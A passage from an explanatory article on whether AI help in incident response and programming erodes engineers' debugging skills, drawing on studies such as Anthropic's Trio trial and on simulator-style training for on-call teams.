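The comparison with factories is limited because a plant operator may do little besides watch. On-call engineers usually also write and review the software they look after, which keeps some of their knowledge fresh, though this helps less as agents write more of the code. But AI may give engineers plenty of practice if the extra code causes more incidents, a possibility Uptime Labs raises in InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026). Reed says the main effect of AI on his life so far has been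 more incidents.

### Does skill really fade?

Elizabeth cites a medical study of endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel, before and after they used AI for a period. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28% before that period to 22% after it. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could have contributed, but the drop is large for a skill the doctors already had.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when the researchers lowered the cost of asking. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overstated their ability. Because people who ask for help may be weaker to begin with, the study also estimated each person's starting ability. People who did more of the reasoning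 themselves still improved more.

A manager would find it hard to tell from the work alone whether an engineer is still practising or has replaced practice with AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. One sign of AI use was fewer quick retries while debugging. Yao argues that two programmers can hand in the same AI-assisted answers although only one of them has practised.

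### Anthropic's trial with a new library

The most relevant trial for debugging comes from Anthropic, which had little commercial reason to want the result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, running GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small programs and then took a quiz without AI.

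According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

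The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find errors in code and explain them. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They offer the plausible explanation that people without AI ran into more errors while programming and had to resolve them alone, which is how programmers learn to debug.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

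| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
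| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who handed their errors to the assistant were the slowest and learned the least. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. But the first group may have had the most errors because they were already struggling, and the groups were so small that a second trial could produce very different scores.

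Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding. They took the quiz right after the task, so the trial did not measure whether the gap lasts. They were also learning something new, as an engineer joining an on-call team would be, rather than working on a system they had run for years. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because an engineer using one does not have to think about what to ask.

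### How the average can improve while the worst outages get longer

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that AI will lower average resolution time while complex incidents take much longer to resolve. He has no data for this, but both could happen at once. If an agent cut routine incidents from 40 minutes to ten, and engineers who were out of practice took 50% longer on the hard ones, the average would still fall if routine incidents were common enough.

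| | Incidents a year | Length before | Length with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Hard | 10 | 240 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Average of all 100 | | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

The average falls by 25%, so the company could reasonably report that AI has made it faster. The average would rise above 60 minutes only if hard outages lasted more than 510 minutes, over twice their old length. If each minute of a hard outage affects five times as many customers as a minute of a routine one, total harm to customers rises by 21%, even though total downtime falls by a quarter.

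Reporting hard outages separately would help, but they are so rare that the change would be hard to detect. Meta would need about 215 hard outages before the agent and 215 after it to be fairly sure of detecting a 50% increase, assuming the same spread as in its hypothetical randomized test. Hard outages probably vary less than incidents in general, but even with half the spread, Meta would need about 54 on each side, or more than ten years of records in total.

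Kalache's prediction also depends on the agent not helping with hard outages. Those outages would get shorter too if the agent saved more diagnosis time than engineers' lost practice added. Agents did poorly on the hardest faults in tests, but stronger models have been improving quickly.

### Can assistants teach, and let people sleep?

Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible. 36.9% described work they previously could not do, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and finishing a task with AI does not show that a developer could do it alone.

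In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said they learned less deeply with AI than they would have by reading, searching and trial and error, though one developer compared it to a tutor who adapts the answer to the person asking. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers no longer took basic questions about syntax or libraries to senior colleagues, and instead asked them mainly about project conventions, business rules and design. This frees senior engineers' time and may leave them more of it to teach the local knowledge that assistants lack.

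Clearer explanations don't guarantee better debugging. In *Beyond the Traceback*, people found AI-written error messages more readable and less tiring than the standard ones, but they did not fix significantly more bugs or fix them faster. Better evidence that an assistant can teach comes from the group in Anthropic's trial that asked about concepts, although its members chose that approach rather than being assigned to it.

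The evidence on newcomers to on-call work comes mostly from vendors. Datadog's *Democratizing Incident Response with AI at Riot Games* (2026), an announcement for a customer's talk, describes AI giving junior engineers at the video-game company knowledge they used to get by paging a senior one. That could well shorten incidents. The announcement doesn't show whether the juniors could manage without the tool a year later, which is the question Bainbridge's argument raises.

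Sparing people night calls is the most appealing benefit, but it has the least research behind it. Kalache describes how good it feels when a tool fixes a capacity problem without waking anyone, but gives no figures on sleep or errors. Rested engineers probably make better decisions, but they also lose practice when an agent takes the routine night calls. If eight people share the 90 routine incidents in the example, each handles about 11 a year. If an agent resolves them all, each person is left with only one or two hard outages a year.

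### Practising on simulated outages

A team can replace some of that practice during working hours. In a game day, engineers break a system on purpose or act out a failure, and respond as if it were real. Reed recommends such exercises so that responders have already prepared ways to buy time when they need them. Kalache points to airlines. Jet engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never see a shutdown outside a simulator. US rules still require captains to have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months.

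Kalache also cites TransAsia Flight 235, which had an engine problem soon after take-off. The crew misidentified the problem, and the aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning, although it could have flown on the other engine. He uses the crash to argue for training, but airline pilots already practise handling engine failures, so the crash also shows that practice doesn't guarantee the right diagnosis.

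Kalache's employer, Rootly, has built a simulated shop outage with Uptime Labs, in which an engineer leads the response while language models play the chief executive and customer support. Both companies sell products for incident response. Neither Kalache nor InfoQ reports whether people who train this way resolve real outages faster. He also suggests asking an agent to explain how it reached a diagnosis, but thinks watching an agent work is a poor substitute for doing the work oneself.

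Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody knows about, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for working out unfamiliar problems, not set responses to known ones. If the shop staged a memory leak, the useful lesson would be to look for the first abnormal measurement, which also works for faults unrelated to memory. Bainbridge also suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. An on-call team could do this by having an engineer diagnose some low-risk alerts before reading the agent's answer.

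A company could also use the tools for testing agents to find out whether exercises work. It could choose half of its on-call engineers at random for monthly exercises, then give every engineer the same unfamiliar staged outage without AI and compare how long each group takes to find the right cause. Running the staged outage again with an assistant that sometimes names the wrong service would show how far engineers follow it. Morey, Rayo and Woods ran this kind of experiment with nurses.
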